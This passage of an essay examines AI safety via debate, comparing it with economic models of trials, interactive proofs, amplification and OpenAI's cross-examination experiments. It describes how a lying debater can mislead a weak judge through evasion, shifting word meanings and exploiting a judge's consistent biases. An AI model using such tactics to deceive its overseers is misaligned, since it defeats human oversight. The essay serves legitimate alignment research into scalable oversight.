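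A more suspicious judge might have managed with the seller alone, by assuming that the hull was bad if he didn't mention it. But she would have to know that hulls matter and that the seller had looked at this one. An overseer of a very capable AI system often lacks this kind of knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts's result suggests that a second party can make up for it, which is probably the best theoretical argument for debate outside complexity theory.

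The result assumes, among other things, that the parties are truly opposed. If the buyer and the seller had agreed to hide part of the price from the tax office, neither would reveal it. AI debate addresses this by making the game zero-sum, so that neither debater can gain from both staying silent.

Another assumption is that the judge weighs the evidence fairly. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes two attempts to relax it. Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi imagined a jury estimating how often a coin lands heads. One party shows the jury only heads and the other only tails, and each pays for every toss. The jury naively treats what it sees as a random sample and starts out favouring one side. In their numerical examples, the jury still reached the right estimate. Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino then changed the form of the bias so that it multiplied the evidence instead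 of adding to it. The bias no longer went away, and under some conditions the parties' evidence made it worse.

The boat case shows why this form of bias is harder to fix. If the judge counts each of the seller's facts double, she will award £3,000, which is £1,000 out, even after hearing all six facts.

### When the parties can lie

The boat case assumes that nobody can fake a fact, which is unrealistic for witnesses and even more so for language models. Emons and Fluet drop this assumption. In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant both know the true damages. Each can stay silent or pay a fixed cost to testify, and those who testify can exaggerate at an extra cost that grows with the square of the exaggeration.

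The two parties never both testify. If the true figure is close to what the arbiter expected, testifying isn't worth the fixed cost, so both stay silent and the arbiter awards the expected figure. If the truth is further away, the party it favours testifies and exaggerates. The exaggeration is larger for more extreme cases but levels off. The arbiter knows how much exaggeration to expect, subtracts it and awards the correct amount.

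So a judge can cope with lies if they are costly and predictable. But Emons and Fluet note that if falsifying costs nothing, the parties' information is purely private. The judge then has no reason to believe a high figure more than a low one. A language model can make up a supporting detail about as easily as it can report a real one. In debate, the deterrent to lying has to come from the opponent, who must be able to expose the lie in a way the judge can follow.

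They find that the inquisitorial procedure, in which the arbiter decides whom to summon, works better when the arbiter cares either a great deal about accuracy or hardly at all. An arbiter who cares a great deal can summon the parties, who might otherwise stay silent when it suits them. One who hardly cares can save everyone the expense by summoning nobody. Between these extremes, leaving the decision to the parties can be better.

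### Why pay a partisan

In the boat case the parties already know the facts. Usually somebody has to find them, and Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked in *Advocates* (1999) who should do it.

Suppose a town council can cut a bus route, extend it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for cutting it and evidence for extending it. If both turn up, they cancel out and the council leaves the route alone. The council cannot see how hard an investigator works, so it has to base the investigator's pay on its final decision.

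Suppose the council hires one impartial investigator and pays a bonus if the route changes. Once the investigator has found evidence for cutting the route, looking for evidence for extending it can only put the bonus at risk. If the council instead pays the bonus for leaving the route alone, the investigator can earn it without searching. With two advocates, one paid if the council cuts the route and the other paid if it extends the route, each has a reason to search.

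In the model, the council can pay only for decisions. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that also pay for the evidence itself, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

This fits AI debate better than it fits a trial. Most barristers get their fee whether they win or lose, but a debater in training gets its reward only from the verdict, as the advocates do in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

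Shin (1998) compares the two procedures in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*. He assumes that an arbitrator who investigates alone is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Even then, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, because the arbitrator can decide which party has the burden of proof.

The intuition is that a well-informed party's silence is itself evidence. If the seller owned the boat for ten years and has nothing to show about the hull, the arbitrator can hold this against him, because he would almost certainly have good evidence if the hull were sound. She learns much less when her own search turns up nothing. An earlier version, Shin (1996), describes this as increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. Improvements in the arbitrator's own information don't have this effect.

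But the arbitrator has to know roughly how well informed each party is. If the seller had bought the boat the day before, his silence would mean little. In AI debate, the judge may have no idea what the debaters know, though if they are copies of one system, she can at least assume they know about the same amount.

### A judge with time for two arguments

Milgrom and Roberts's judge listens to everything, but the listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2001) can process only a limited amount. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the debate rules that give her the best chance of reaching the right conclusion.

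In their example, each of five equally important aspects of a question favours one of two debaters, so there are 32 possible cases. The right conclusion is the one that at least three aspects support. Debaters can raise only points that actually support their side, and the listener has time for two points in total.

If one debater makes both points and the other says nothing, even the best rule gives the wrong answer in 4 of the 32 cases. If one debater makes a point and the other then replies, the listener can reduce this to 3, for example with the following rule.

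| Opening point | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

This rule looks unfair because aspect 4 is a good reply to aspect 3 but not to aspect 1, even though all five aspects are equally important. It works because the choice of opening gives the listener information about aspects that neither debater mentions. A debater who opens with aspect 1 is in effect claiming to have aspect 2 as well, because otherwise the opponent would reply with aspect 2 and win.

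The economists Glazer and Rubinstein take up this oddity in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*. They show that the common feeling that a counterargument's strength depends on the argument it answers can be part of the best way to listen to a debate, and need not be a fallacy.

The rule works only if the listener sticks to it and both debaters know it. A jury seems unlikely to follow the table above. But the judge in an AI debate also sees only a small part of the case, and there too, better rules for what counts as a reply can make up for some of what the judge does not see.

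### The same model with AI debaters

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model of AI debate that closely resembles economists' models of trials. Two debaters know everything about the world and take turns revealing one feature of it. The judge updates correctly on each feature but treats it as if it had been picked at random, as Froeb and Kobayashi's jury does. The paper cites a game theory textbook that Rubinstein co-wrote, but not his paper on debates or anything by Milgrom and Roberts. Kovařík and Carey seem to have reached the same kind of model through work on AI.

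If each debater has *N* turns and the answer depends on at most *N* features, the judge reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal every relevant feature alone. With even one more relevant feature, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible.

The judge does better when each piece of evidence counts separately, because the error then depends only on the difference between what the two sides left unsaid. If the parties in the boat case could mention only two facts each, the award would be £3,000, which is £1,000 too low, because the buyer still had two good facts left and the seller had none.

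Kovařík and Carey also describe questions that debate handles badly. Suppose a contract is valid only if it meets ten conditions, and it meets all of them. The honest debater has to show all ten, while the liar only has to avoid mentioning any of them, so the liar wins a debate with nine turns each.

Shin's argument about silence, which comes from the economics of trials, suggests a way out. The liar would have immediately named any condition that had failed, so a judge who knew this could conclude after one round that all ten were met. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their judge draws no conclusions from silence. The 2018 proposal needs a judge who does, because otherwise one line of argument could not stand for the whole tree.

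Silence doesn't help with every hard question. A debater can keep raising unlikely problems, each of which takes the opponent a turn to explain away, until time runs out. In court, a judge can tell a lawyer to move on. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this problem by changing who speaks first. If that makes a big difference to the result, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. An AI developer can run the same debate twice to check, which a court can't easily do with a trial.

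### Trial and debate compared

The models leave out most of the rules that make a trial a trial.

| | Adversarial criminal trial | Debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | The charge fixes them | Each debater chooses an answer, and both may choose the same one |
| Burden of proof | The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Neither debater has it, except that one who claims the question is unanswerable must show why |
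| Evidence | Judges keep out some hearsay and other misleading material | Debaters may argue as they like, but the parts of a source they reveal must be genuine |
| Lying | Witnesses who lie on oath risk prosecution for perjury | A debater caught lying loses the game |
| Advocates | Their quality depends partly on money | Both come from the same self-play training |
| Appeal | A higher court can review the case | The basic game has none |
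| One exposed flaw | A party can often still win on its other points | It is enough to decide the game |

The advocates in debate are more equal than those in court. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure provides any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But what each side spends on investigation depends mainly on its wealth, so the inquisitorial procedure may still be better overall. Debate between two copies of the same AI system avoids this inequality.

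The lack of an appeal matters less in debate than in a courtroom. A wrongful conviction can ruin someone's life, but a wrong verdict in training is one bad signal among thousands, and random mistakes should mostly cancel out. Mistakes that judges make consistently are more dangerous, because debaters will learn to exploit them during training. An appeal to a similar judge wouldn't correct these mistakes, and neither would the majority vote of several judges that Irving and colleagues suggest.

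Perjury is a bigger difference between debate and a courtroom. A witness who lies under oath may face prison even if the lie comes out years later. In debate, a lie can be punished only if the opponent exposes it before the debate ends. Irving and colleagues would let the judge punish a misleading statement that the other debater has exposed, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

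The rule about exposed flaws differs most from ordinary argument. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debaters lose marks for failing to answer every point their opponents make. In AI debate, a debater needs only to show that one of the opponent's points is bad. The closest legal parallel is the old maxim that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything, which at most permits jurors to disregard the rest of the testimony.

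Irving and colleagues worry that judges will find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe Bob because of the moving one. For cases that rest on many weak clues, as criminal cases often do, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak clue only if the debater who offered it had overstated their confidence in it.

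In civil cases, each party has to set out its claim before the trial and can't easily switch to another if the first goes badly. A similar rule made a measurable difference in Irving and colleagues' own experiment, in which two programs argued about which digit appeared in a handwritten image by revealing a few pixels to a judge who saw nothing else. With six pixels, the honest player won 74.4% of games if the liar could change its story along the way, and 88.9% if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%.

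### Who has to lie

Of the differences from a courtroom, Irving and colleagues care most about how sides are chosen. A defence lawyer has to defend a guilty client, but the 2018 proposal does not assign any debater to defend a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues say this is because they do not want to train systems to deceive people, and because they could not assign one debater to mislead the judge without already knowing which answers were misleading.

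In their digit-game experiments, by contrast, they made one player honest and the other a liar. For a similar game in which people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, they recommend choosing sides at random so that one person has to lie. Otherwise both might tell the truth out of habit, and nobody would learn whether lying can win. If the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play perfectly would become honest.

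Most later experiments also assign one debater the false answer, which makes them closer to a trial than to the 2018 proposal. They measure how well a judge copes when a capable advocate has to defend something false, which is a question about courts as much as about AI. They do not directly show which answer a debater would choose freely, and the proposal depends on that choice. If training worked as Irving and colleagues hope, both debaters would usually pick the true answer, and the contest these experiments study would be rare.

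## View three: debate is a new training method

A barrister who loses a case may argue the next one differently, but debate training changes the model directly. After each game, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model so that arguments like the winning ones become more likely and arguments like the losing ones less likely. Over many thousands of games, the verdicts determine what kind of system the debater becomes.

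If debate is a new approach, it is probably because it uses verdicts to train the prover. The aim is a prover whose answers people might be able to trust even when no opponent is there to check them. Courts and proof systems have nothing like this. A court tries to reach the right verdict in the case before it, and the theory of interactive proofs is about what a verifier can safely learn from a given prover, however dishonest.

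### Verdicts as rewards

Most verdicts in debate training would come from a model that predicts human verdicts. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving points out that this works only if judging is easier than debating. If the predictor needed human-level ability before the debater could start training, developers would first have to align the predictor some other way. Irving considers this problem unresolved.

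*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version of debate from New York University and Anthropic in which the reward depends on the judge's confidence rather than being all or nothing. A judge who is 75% sure of answer A gives debater A a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. A judge who stays at 50% favours neither. Bowman wants judges to stay at 50% until the evidence settles the question, even if one side has clearly argued better.

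In the interview, Irving lists several ways developers can use the trained debater. The quickest is to ask a question and take the debater's first move, which is its answer. For more confidence, they can simulate a thousand debates on the question and see which answer tends to win. A person who wants to know why an answer is right can judge a few of the debates themselves.

The opening move can also be a long piece of work. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, each write a 300-page book on ethics and then argue about whose is better. If Bob has hidden a malicious argument in the middle of his book, Alice only has to point to the page. The judge reads hardly any of either book, but each debater can point to any page of the other's, so the best opening move is to write a good book.

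Both debaters can be the same network. Irving explains that developers would reward a language model for giving a good answer, then flip the reward and have the same model try to refute its own answer. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They think this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Courts have no comparable access to what happens inside a witness's head.

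All of this depends on self-play leading to honesty, which no theory guarantees. The 2018 paper describes one way it could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, gradually forget how to expose them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Developers can guard against this by training the debater against its old versions. DeepMind did this for AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, but found it unnecessary for later versions.

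### How much of the training was new

Most of debate's parts already existed in 2018. Self-play had produced the best Go programs. Since 2014, researchers had been training image generators against a second network that tried to tell generated images from real ones. In 2017, Christiano and others trained a model to predict human preferences and used its predictions as rewards. "AI safety via debate" cites all of this work. It adds a game in which the moves are arguments and a judge's opinion replaces the score.

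"AI safety via debate" also didn't train any debaters. In its handwritten-digit experiment, only the judge was trained, and that training ended before the games began. A search program with full access to the judge played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move. The experiment therefore tested whether honesty wins when both sides play well, but not whether training a model on the judge's verdicts would lead it to be honest.

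By December 2023, Bowman could report results from training debaters. Two debaters based on Anthropic's Claude 2 each wrote one essay for their assigned answer, and another copy of Claude 2 judged. The researchers improved the debaters with reinforcement learning and by picking the most persuasive of several drafts. This raised the debaters' Elo rating, a chess measure of playing strength, by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a player with that advantage wins about 64% of the time. The judge also became more accurate during training, even though the debater defending the wrong answer also improved.

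That result is encouraging, but the researchers trained the judge using the correct answers, alternating its training with the debaters'. Irving and colleagues had warned against training the judge and debaters together, because such a test relies on already knowing the truth, while debate is supposed to work when nobody knows it.

Bowman's version also gives up some of what made the 2018 proposal distinctive. The debaters do not choose their answers, and a person is meant to check the winning argument so carefully that it comes close to being a proof. Bowman compares this to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect. More checking by the judge makes the result depend less on whether training made the debater honest.

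### Amplification

The AI safety method most similar to debate is amplification, which Christiano had been developing for some years. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification as a way to build a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones.

Suppose a town wants to know whether to close an old bridge. The person in charge can't answer that directly, but can split it into smaller questions, such as whether the bridge is safe, how many people use it and how long the detour would be. Whether the bridge is safe depends on the state of the cables and the weight of the traffic. Copies of an AI model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. The model can then handle somewhat harder questions, so the person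 can start the next round with a harder one.

Irving and colleagues divide the work into three roles:

- The Questioner splits a question into subquestions.
- The Answerer answers them.
- The Checker combines the answers.

In the basic version, all three learn by imitating examples, mostly from people, with no reward for winning. Christiano and colleagues compare the method to Expert Iteration, the technique behind AlphaZero, except that amplification has no outside score to optimize.

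The full set of questions about the bridge forms a tree. If every question splits into three and the tree is ten levels deep, there are 59,049 questions at the bottom. Amplification needs the answers throughout the tree to be right. In a debate, Alice says that the bridge should stay open, and Bob picks the subquestion where he thinks her case is weakest, perhaps the state of the cables. He then picks the weakest point in her answer about the cables, and after ten such steps they have followed one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. As in the holiday debate, that path can stand for the whole tree, because a strong opponent would have steered towards any false subanswer.

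The 2018 paper points out that debate and amplification also match in complexity theory. Debate reaches the class PSPACE through games of polynomial length. PSPACE can also be defined in a way that fits amplification, as the class of problems that a recursive procedure, one that calls itself on smaller pieces of a problem, can solve if the calls go only polynomially deep.

### Who chooses the next question

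The main difference is that a person chooses the subquestions in ordinary amplification, while in debate an opponent does. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gives the example of a hiring decision where everyone involved wants to be fair, but the name on the CV sounds black, and this subtly affects the answer to every subquestion. Nobody thinks to ask whether the name is making a difference, but in a debate, the opponent can win by bringing it up.

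Letting an opponent choose can also make the process much shorter. Suppose a person can compare any two of 64 holiday destinations. Amplification could find the best one with a knockout tournament, which would take six rounds. In debate, Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so two statements are enough for any number of destinations.

But this only works if Bob is capable enough. If Alice claims that there are no black swans and exactly one exists, Bob has to find it or he will lose to a false claim. Amplification requires less of the AI system at each step and more of the person who chooses the questions. Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on similar methods, were more optimistic than Irving about people's ability to choose them well. They thought a person deciding where to go on holiday could start by asking what a good way to decide would be.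 Irving hoped debate would let people simply compare Alaska with Bali.

Small changes bring the methods even closer together. If developers trained the Questioner to catch the Answerer's mistakes, amplification would also involve self-play. In an online discussion of Irving and colleagues' proposal, a co-author who is almost certainly Christiano describes a version of amplification in which the model offers two answers and a person picks the better one, with help from the model on subquestions. This version is very nearly a debate, except that amplification rewards a subanswer for being good, while debate rewards it for helping one side win.

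Debate is therefore less of a departure than the 2018 paper's title suggests. Irving himself calls it "a version of" amplification. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduces it in much the same way in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Someone who thinks debate was new in 2018 mostly has to count a relative of amplification as a new method, or credit debate with the whole family of methods.

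### How Irving got to debate

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving begins his account of debate's invention with a worry that amplification might waste a lot of computing power by splitting questions, and that developers would then prefer faster, less safe methods.

Irving had also been thinking about how people could supervise answers they didn't understand. Developers might train a second module to explain the answers, but people might not understand the explanations either. They would then need another module to explain those, with no obvious place to stop. This approach looked hopelessly inefficient, and Irving thought of the extra modules as "ridiculous epicycles", after the circles that ancient astronomers kept adding to their models of the planets.

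AlphaGo changed Irving's mind about both problems by showing that a program could become stronger by searching a huge tree of possible moves. He then realized that if the explanation module looked for flaws in answers, and the next module looked for flaws in those criticisms, each module would be trying to beat the one before it. The endless series of explanations would become a two-player game, which machine learning was already good at.

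Irving thought it mattered that debate has only two players, that it is zero-sum (one player's loss is the other's gain), and that both players can see everything. Computers can efficiently solve small two-player zero-sum games. Finding an equilibrium is probably much harder with more players or partly shared interests. Poker is also zero-sum, but its hidden cards make the algorithms more complicated.

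Some of the worry about efficiency remained. Irving pointed out that a debate about the average height of everyone in the world would have to keep dividing the population in half, which takes about 33 steps, while any ordinary program could estimate the answer from a sample. For this case, he suggested having a debater name a height, picking a person at random, and penalizing the debater by the square of the difference, which makes naming the true average the best strategy. He had no equally neat solution for a forecaster who has looked at years of weather data and just feels that it will rain tomorrow.

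### The idea in 2015

Irving seems to be describing AlphaGo Zero more than the original AlphaGo. He says the program searched for better moves during training and then learned from what it found, as AlphaGo Zero did. The original AlphaGo, published in January 2016, learned first from human games and used search mainly when playing. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, so if Irving meant that program, he probably had his idea only a few months before the debate paper came out in May 2018.

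But another co-author, almost certainly Christiano, had been thinking about debate for longer. In the 2018 online discussion, he worries that an error deep in an amplification tree might never come up during training, whereas a debater could deliberately steer the argument towards it. He calls this "my main argument in favor of debates in 2015", before DeepMind had published either program.

An essay by Christiano, preserved on Arbital as *Human arguments and AI control*, shows what he may have had in mind. It is undated but seems to be from about this time. He imagines a person who has little time, knows little about a subject, and needs help from experts. The experts don't care about the person or the truth. The person can only control what the experts are rewarded for, just as a developer controls how an AI system is trained.

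Christiano gives a "simple and classical example" of a solution. One expert makes a recommendation, a second argues against it, and the person rewards whoever is more persuasive. He suggests testing ideas like this with a few experts, a judge and a hard question, which would take two to eight hours.

This is most of the debate game, with two opponents, a weaker judge and a reward for persuading the judge. Christiano meant it as a model for training AI. It lacks the 2018 version's long exchange of replies, free choice of answers for both sides and training by self-play. Irving's story about AlphaGo is therefore probably a good account of how he reached debate and where the self-play came from, but it is less convincing about the origin of the idea of rewarding the winning argument. The story doesn't conflict with the essay, since Irving says he got to debate partly by talking to Christiano.

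The essay also complicates the claim that debate was new. Christiano considered the core of debate an obvious old idea, although he didn't say where it came from. He added that he didn't know of any research on the general problem and would be glad to find some. Complexity theorists and economists had by then been studying closely related problems for decades, but he may have thought their work too far from the problem of real experts and real laypeople to count.

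### Who acknowledged what, and when

The 2018 paper mentions complexity theory in its abstract and builds a hierarchy of supervision methods on it. Its only source on complexity classes is Sipser's textbook. It never mentions cross-examination or interactive proofs, and its reference list contains no work on interactive proofs. The blog post that Irving and colleagues published on 3 May 2018 leaves out complexity theory and relies on comparisons with expert witnesses and game-playing programs.

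Later documents fill some of the gaps. Irving and Amanda Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) asks for help testing debate on people and lists law among the fields that could contribute. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on experiments OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. For each possible ancestor, the table shows the earliest known acknowledgement by people who worked on debate.

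| Possible ancestor | Acknowledged by | What they wrote about it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | They found debate while trying to understand it better |
| Self-play in Go | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | It shows how debaters could train; Irving called it a source of the idea in 2019 |
| PSPACE | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | It is an analogy that shows what debate could do in theory |
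| Legal argument | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | It is a useful analogy |
| Competitive debating | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Its rules differ from theirs; the source is a radio programme |
| Cross-examination | Barnes and colleagues, by February 2020 | A conversation with Chelsea Voss inspired the rule |
| Interactive proofs | Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023 | Training methods correspond to them at a high level |
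| Alternating machines | Brown-Cohen, Irving and others, 2026 | Earlier theorists asked the same question in other words |

The courtroom has been used from the beginning, but only as a comparison. The 2018 paper cites no legal scholarship, and nobody on the team has described a trial as the source of the idea. In the online discussion, Irving used legal argument as an example of what to avoid. He was hopeful that AI debates could be better than most human ones, partly because lawyers write the rules for legal debates.

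Proof systems, by contrast, appear late in the record and then become more prominent. In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, give complexity theory as the motivation for the original proposal. Irving's involvement gives the claim some weight, but the talk was about new theorems, and a slide explaining why theorists should care about debate is weak evidence of what its inventors were thinking six years earlier. The 2018 paper and the 2019 interview are closer to the event, and both point to amplification.

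### Rediscovery or borrowing

One reading of this record is that Irving and his co-authors arrived at a known structure on their own. They wanted to supervise answers that people couldn't check, tried adding explanations, turned the explanations into criticism and ended up with a game. They then used complexity theory to work out how powerful the game could be.

The details of the 2018 proposal fit this reading quite well. In Go, the player who moves second gets a few extra points, called komi, as compensation, and Irving and colleagues suggest komi for debaters too. They worry that a losing debater will take wild risks, as a losing Go player might start a large fight. They also describe AlphaZero as a form of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. The proposal shows far less influence from the debate systems of the 1990s, which had fixed sides and counted bits.

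The other reading is that complexity theory had already supplied the idea through a textbook. Sipser presents a formula with alternating ∃s and ∀s as a game between two players, and covers both alternating machines and interactive proofs in a later chapter. A student could learn from this, without reading the 1976 papers or hearing the word "debate", that two opponents can settle very hard questions before a weak judge. Researchers seldom cite the original source of something they learned as students, so the missing references are only weak evidence against this reading.

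The inventors very likely already knew about interactive proofs. Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, and Christiano came to AI safety from theoretical computer science. For an early trial of debate with human debaters, Irving's team chose the question of whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP. Irving's series of modules, each finding flaws in the last, also closely resembles the hierarchy of complexity classes in the 2018 paper. He may have found the game promising partly because he already knew how powerful such games could be.

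Irving and his co-authors probably came to debate through amplification and Go, and knew enough complexity theory to recognise what they had found. There is no evidence in the record that anyone started with an interactive proof and put a person in the verifier's place. But their work wasn't as independent of the theory as it would have been if they had never heard of it.

Dated notes from before May 2018 could settle more of this. If PSPACE appears in them before the rules of the game do, the theory probably suggested the game, but if the rules come first, the theory was more likely a way of understanding a game that already existed. The co-authors discussed the project at a retreat in January 2018, so some such notes may exist. Christiano could also explain what he meant by "classical".

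Knowing where amplification came from would also help. If Christiano had designed it with PSPACE in mind, as a recursive procedure with a person at each step, debate's complexity theory would have come from amplification. Debate would then owe a good deal to proof systems even if Irving is entirely right about how he got to it.

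## Cross-examination in courts, in proofs and in AI debate

Cross-examination is the only part of AI debate with a clear parallel in both courts and proof systems. OpenAI's researchers added it in 2019, after the basic game repeatedly failed in trials with people.

### Debates about physics puzzles

Barnes and colleagues had people stand in for the AI debaters. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle well argued before a judge who didn't, one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

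At first the debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of online workers, but worried that the workers were rushing. It then tried smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

The case for debate assumes that an honest debater can direct the argument to the flaw in a lie, but these liars kept moving the argument away from the flaw. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if an iceberg had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the liar asked what "the density varying" meant and added another question.

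Stricter rules helped with this. Each debater had to break their case into a few short claims, and the next round dealt with only one disputed point. But these rules exposed another problem. Debaters had 250 characters for a whole argument and no room to define their terms, so a liar could decide what a word meant after seeing which claim was challenged.

This happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over. In fact, the level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.

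The liar's argument depends on "the iceberg" meaning two things. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the extra submerged ice only replaces the air, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't change. The liar could use whichever meaning suited the claim the honest debater attacked.

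An honest debater could try to explain this to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found it didn't work reliably at that length. The judge also couldn't rule against anyone who was vague, because honest debaters had to be vague too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was to let each debater question a copy of the other, taken at an earlier point in the debate. Suppose Alice is the liar and Bob is honest. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues describe, cross-examination works like this:

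1. Bob picks something that Alice wrote earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of Alice, as she was just after writing it, receives the question. The copy knows nothing about what has happened since.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. Bob can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show the judge.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only if Bob quotes an answer.

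In the write-up's example, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Bob asks a copy of her what "between 5 and 10" means in mathematical symbols.

| What "between 5 and 10" means | Primes in that range | Where Alice's argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5, and at most 10 | 7 | The range has one prime, not two |
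| At least 5, and at most 10 | 5 and 7 | The two ranges overlap, so she has counted 5 twice |

In the example, the copy chooses "more than 5". Bob then attacks the claim that this range contains two primes, and Alice loses. If the copy had chosen "at least 5", he would have attacked the way she added up her figures. Without the copy, Alice could have waited to see which attack Bob made and then picked the meaning that defeated it.

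If Alice's copies give different answers, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. The judge has instructions to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so good evidence that Alice has been misleading is enough for her to lose.

Letting Bob choose from ten answers seems hard on honest debaters. If an honest Alice words one answer in twenty badly, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will be badly worded. She could object when Bob quotes it, but that would use up some of her limited character count.

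Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, though they gave no success rate. They thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. Cross-examination also only forces a liar to settle on one story, which gives the honest debater nothing to attack if the story is long and neither debater can find the flaw in it.

### A map too large to draw

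Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. Barnes and colleagues argue that it expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. These solutions may be exponentially long, so a debater who has found one may be unable to write it down.

Suppose a short computer program describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbered countries. Given any two countries' numbers, it reports whether they share a border. Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours have the same colour, and Bob claims that it can't. Alice's full colouring would be too long to write down, so the judge can only hear about a few countries.

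In an ordinary debate, Bob might ask Alice for the colours of two neighbours. She hears both questions, so she can make up two colours that fit, such as red and green. She could have done the same for a different pair, and she can probably answer this way for a whole debate without having any colouring in mind.

With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about one country and another copy about its neighbour. Neither copy knows what he asked the other. If the copies always give the same colour for the same country, their answers form a single colouring of the whole map. If Bob is right, no valid colouring exists, so two neighbours in this one must have the same colour. Bob finds that pair and asks about it, and the judge only has to compare the two colours and check that the countries share a border.

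If the copies give different colours for the same country, Bob asks several of them about it and shows the judge that some say red and others green. Suppose Alice's copies usually call a country red, but she calls it green in the main debate. Each copy has a better than even chance of answering red, so the chance that none of ten copies does is less than one in a thousand.

This only works if Bob can predict how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume he can, because both debaters are copies of one system and each knows everything the other knows. That is a strong assumption, because two copies arguing for opposite sides may spend their effort on different things, just as two equally good chess players don't know each other's plans. The assumption would be more reasonable if the debaters could see each other's activations, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018.

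The write-up's own argument uses a long computation instead of a map. The halving trick behind the 2018 theorem works only if Alice can state exactly what the program's memory holds. If the memory is too big for the transcript, she can only describe it vaguely, and a huge number of states will fit her description. The phrase "the displacement of the iceberg" is ambiguous in the same way, but it has far fewer possible meanings.

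### Two suspects in separate rooms

By 2019, complexity theorists had been questioning provers separately for more than thirty years. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) gave the verifier two provers who can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start. They compared the provers to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi and then face police questioning in separate rooms.

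They wanted a cryptographic method that let a prover convince a verifier that a claim was true without revealing anything else. Earlier methods relied on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Using several provers who couldn't communicate with each other made those assumptions unnecessary. The researchers suggested, for example, that a bank customer could prove their identity with two cards, which the cash machine would stop from communicating. They also showed that two provers could replace any larger number, but left open whether two could prove more than a single prover could.

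Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, showed that several provers who cannot confer are exactly as powerful as one prover who must fix the answer to every possible question before hearing any. They used this to prove that such proofs cannot go beyond NEXP. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, then proved that two provers are enough for everything in NEXP.

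A single prover who can adapt to the questions can prove only claims in PSPACE. Babai and colleagues call this adaptability a "seemingly slight difference" with an apparently huge effect. Cross-examination makes the same difference in the example of Alice and her map.

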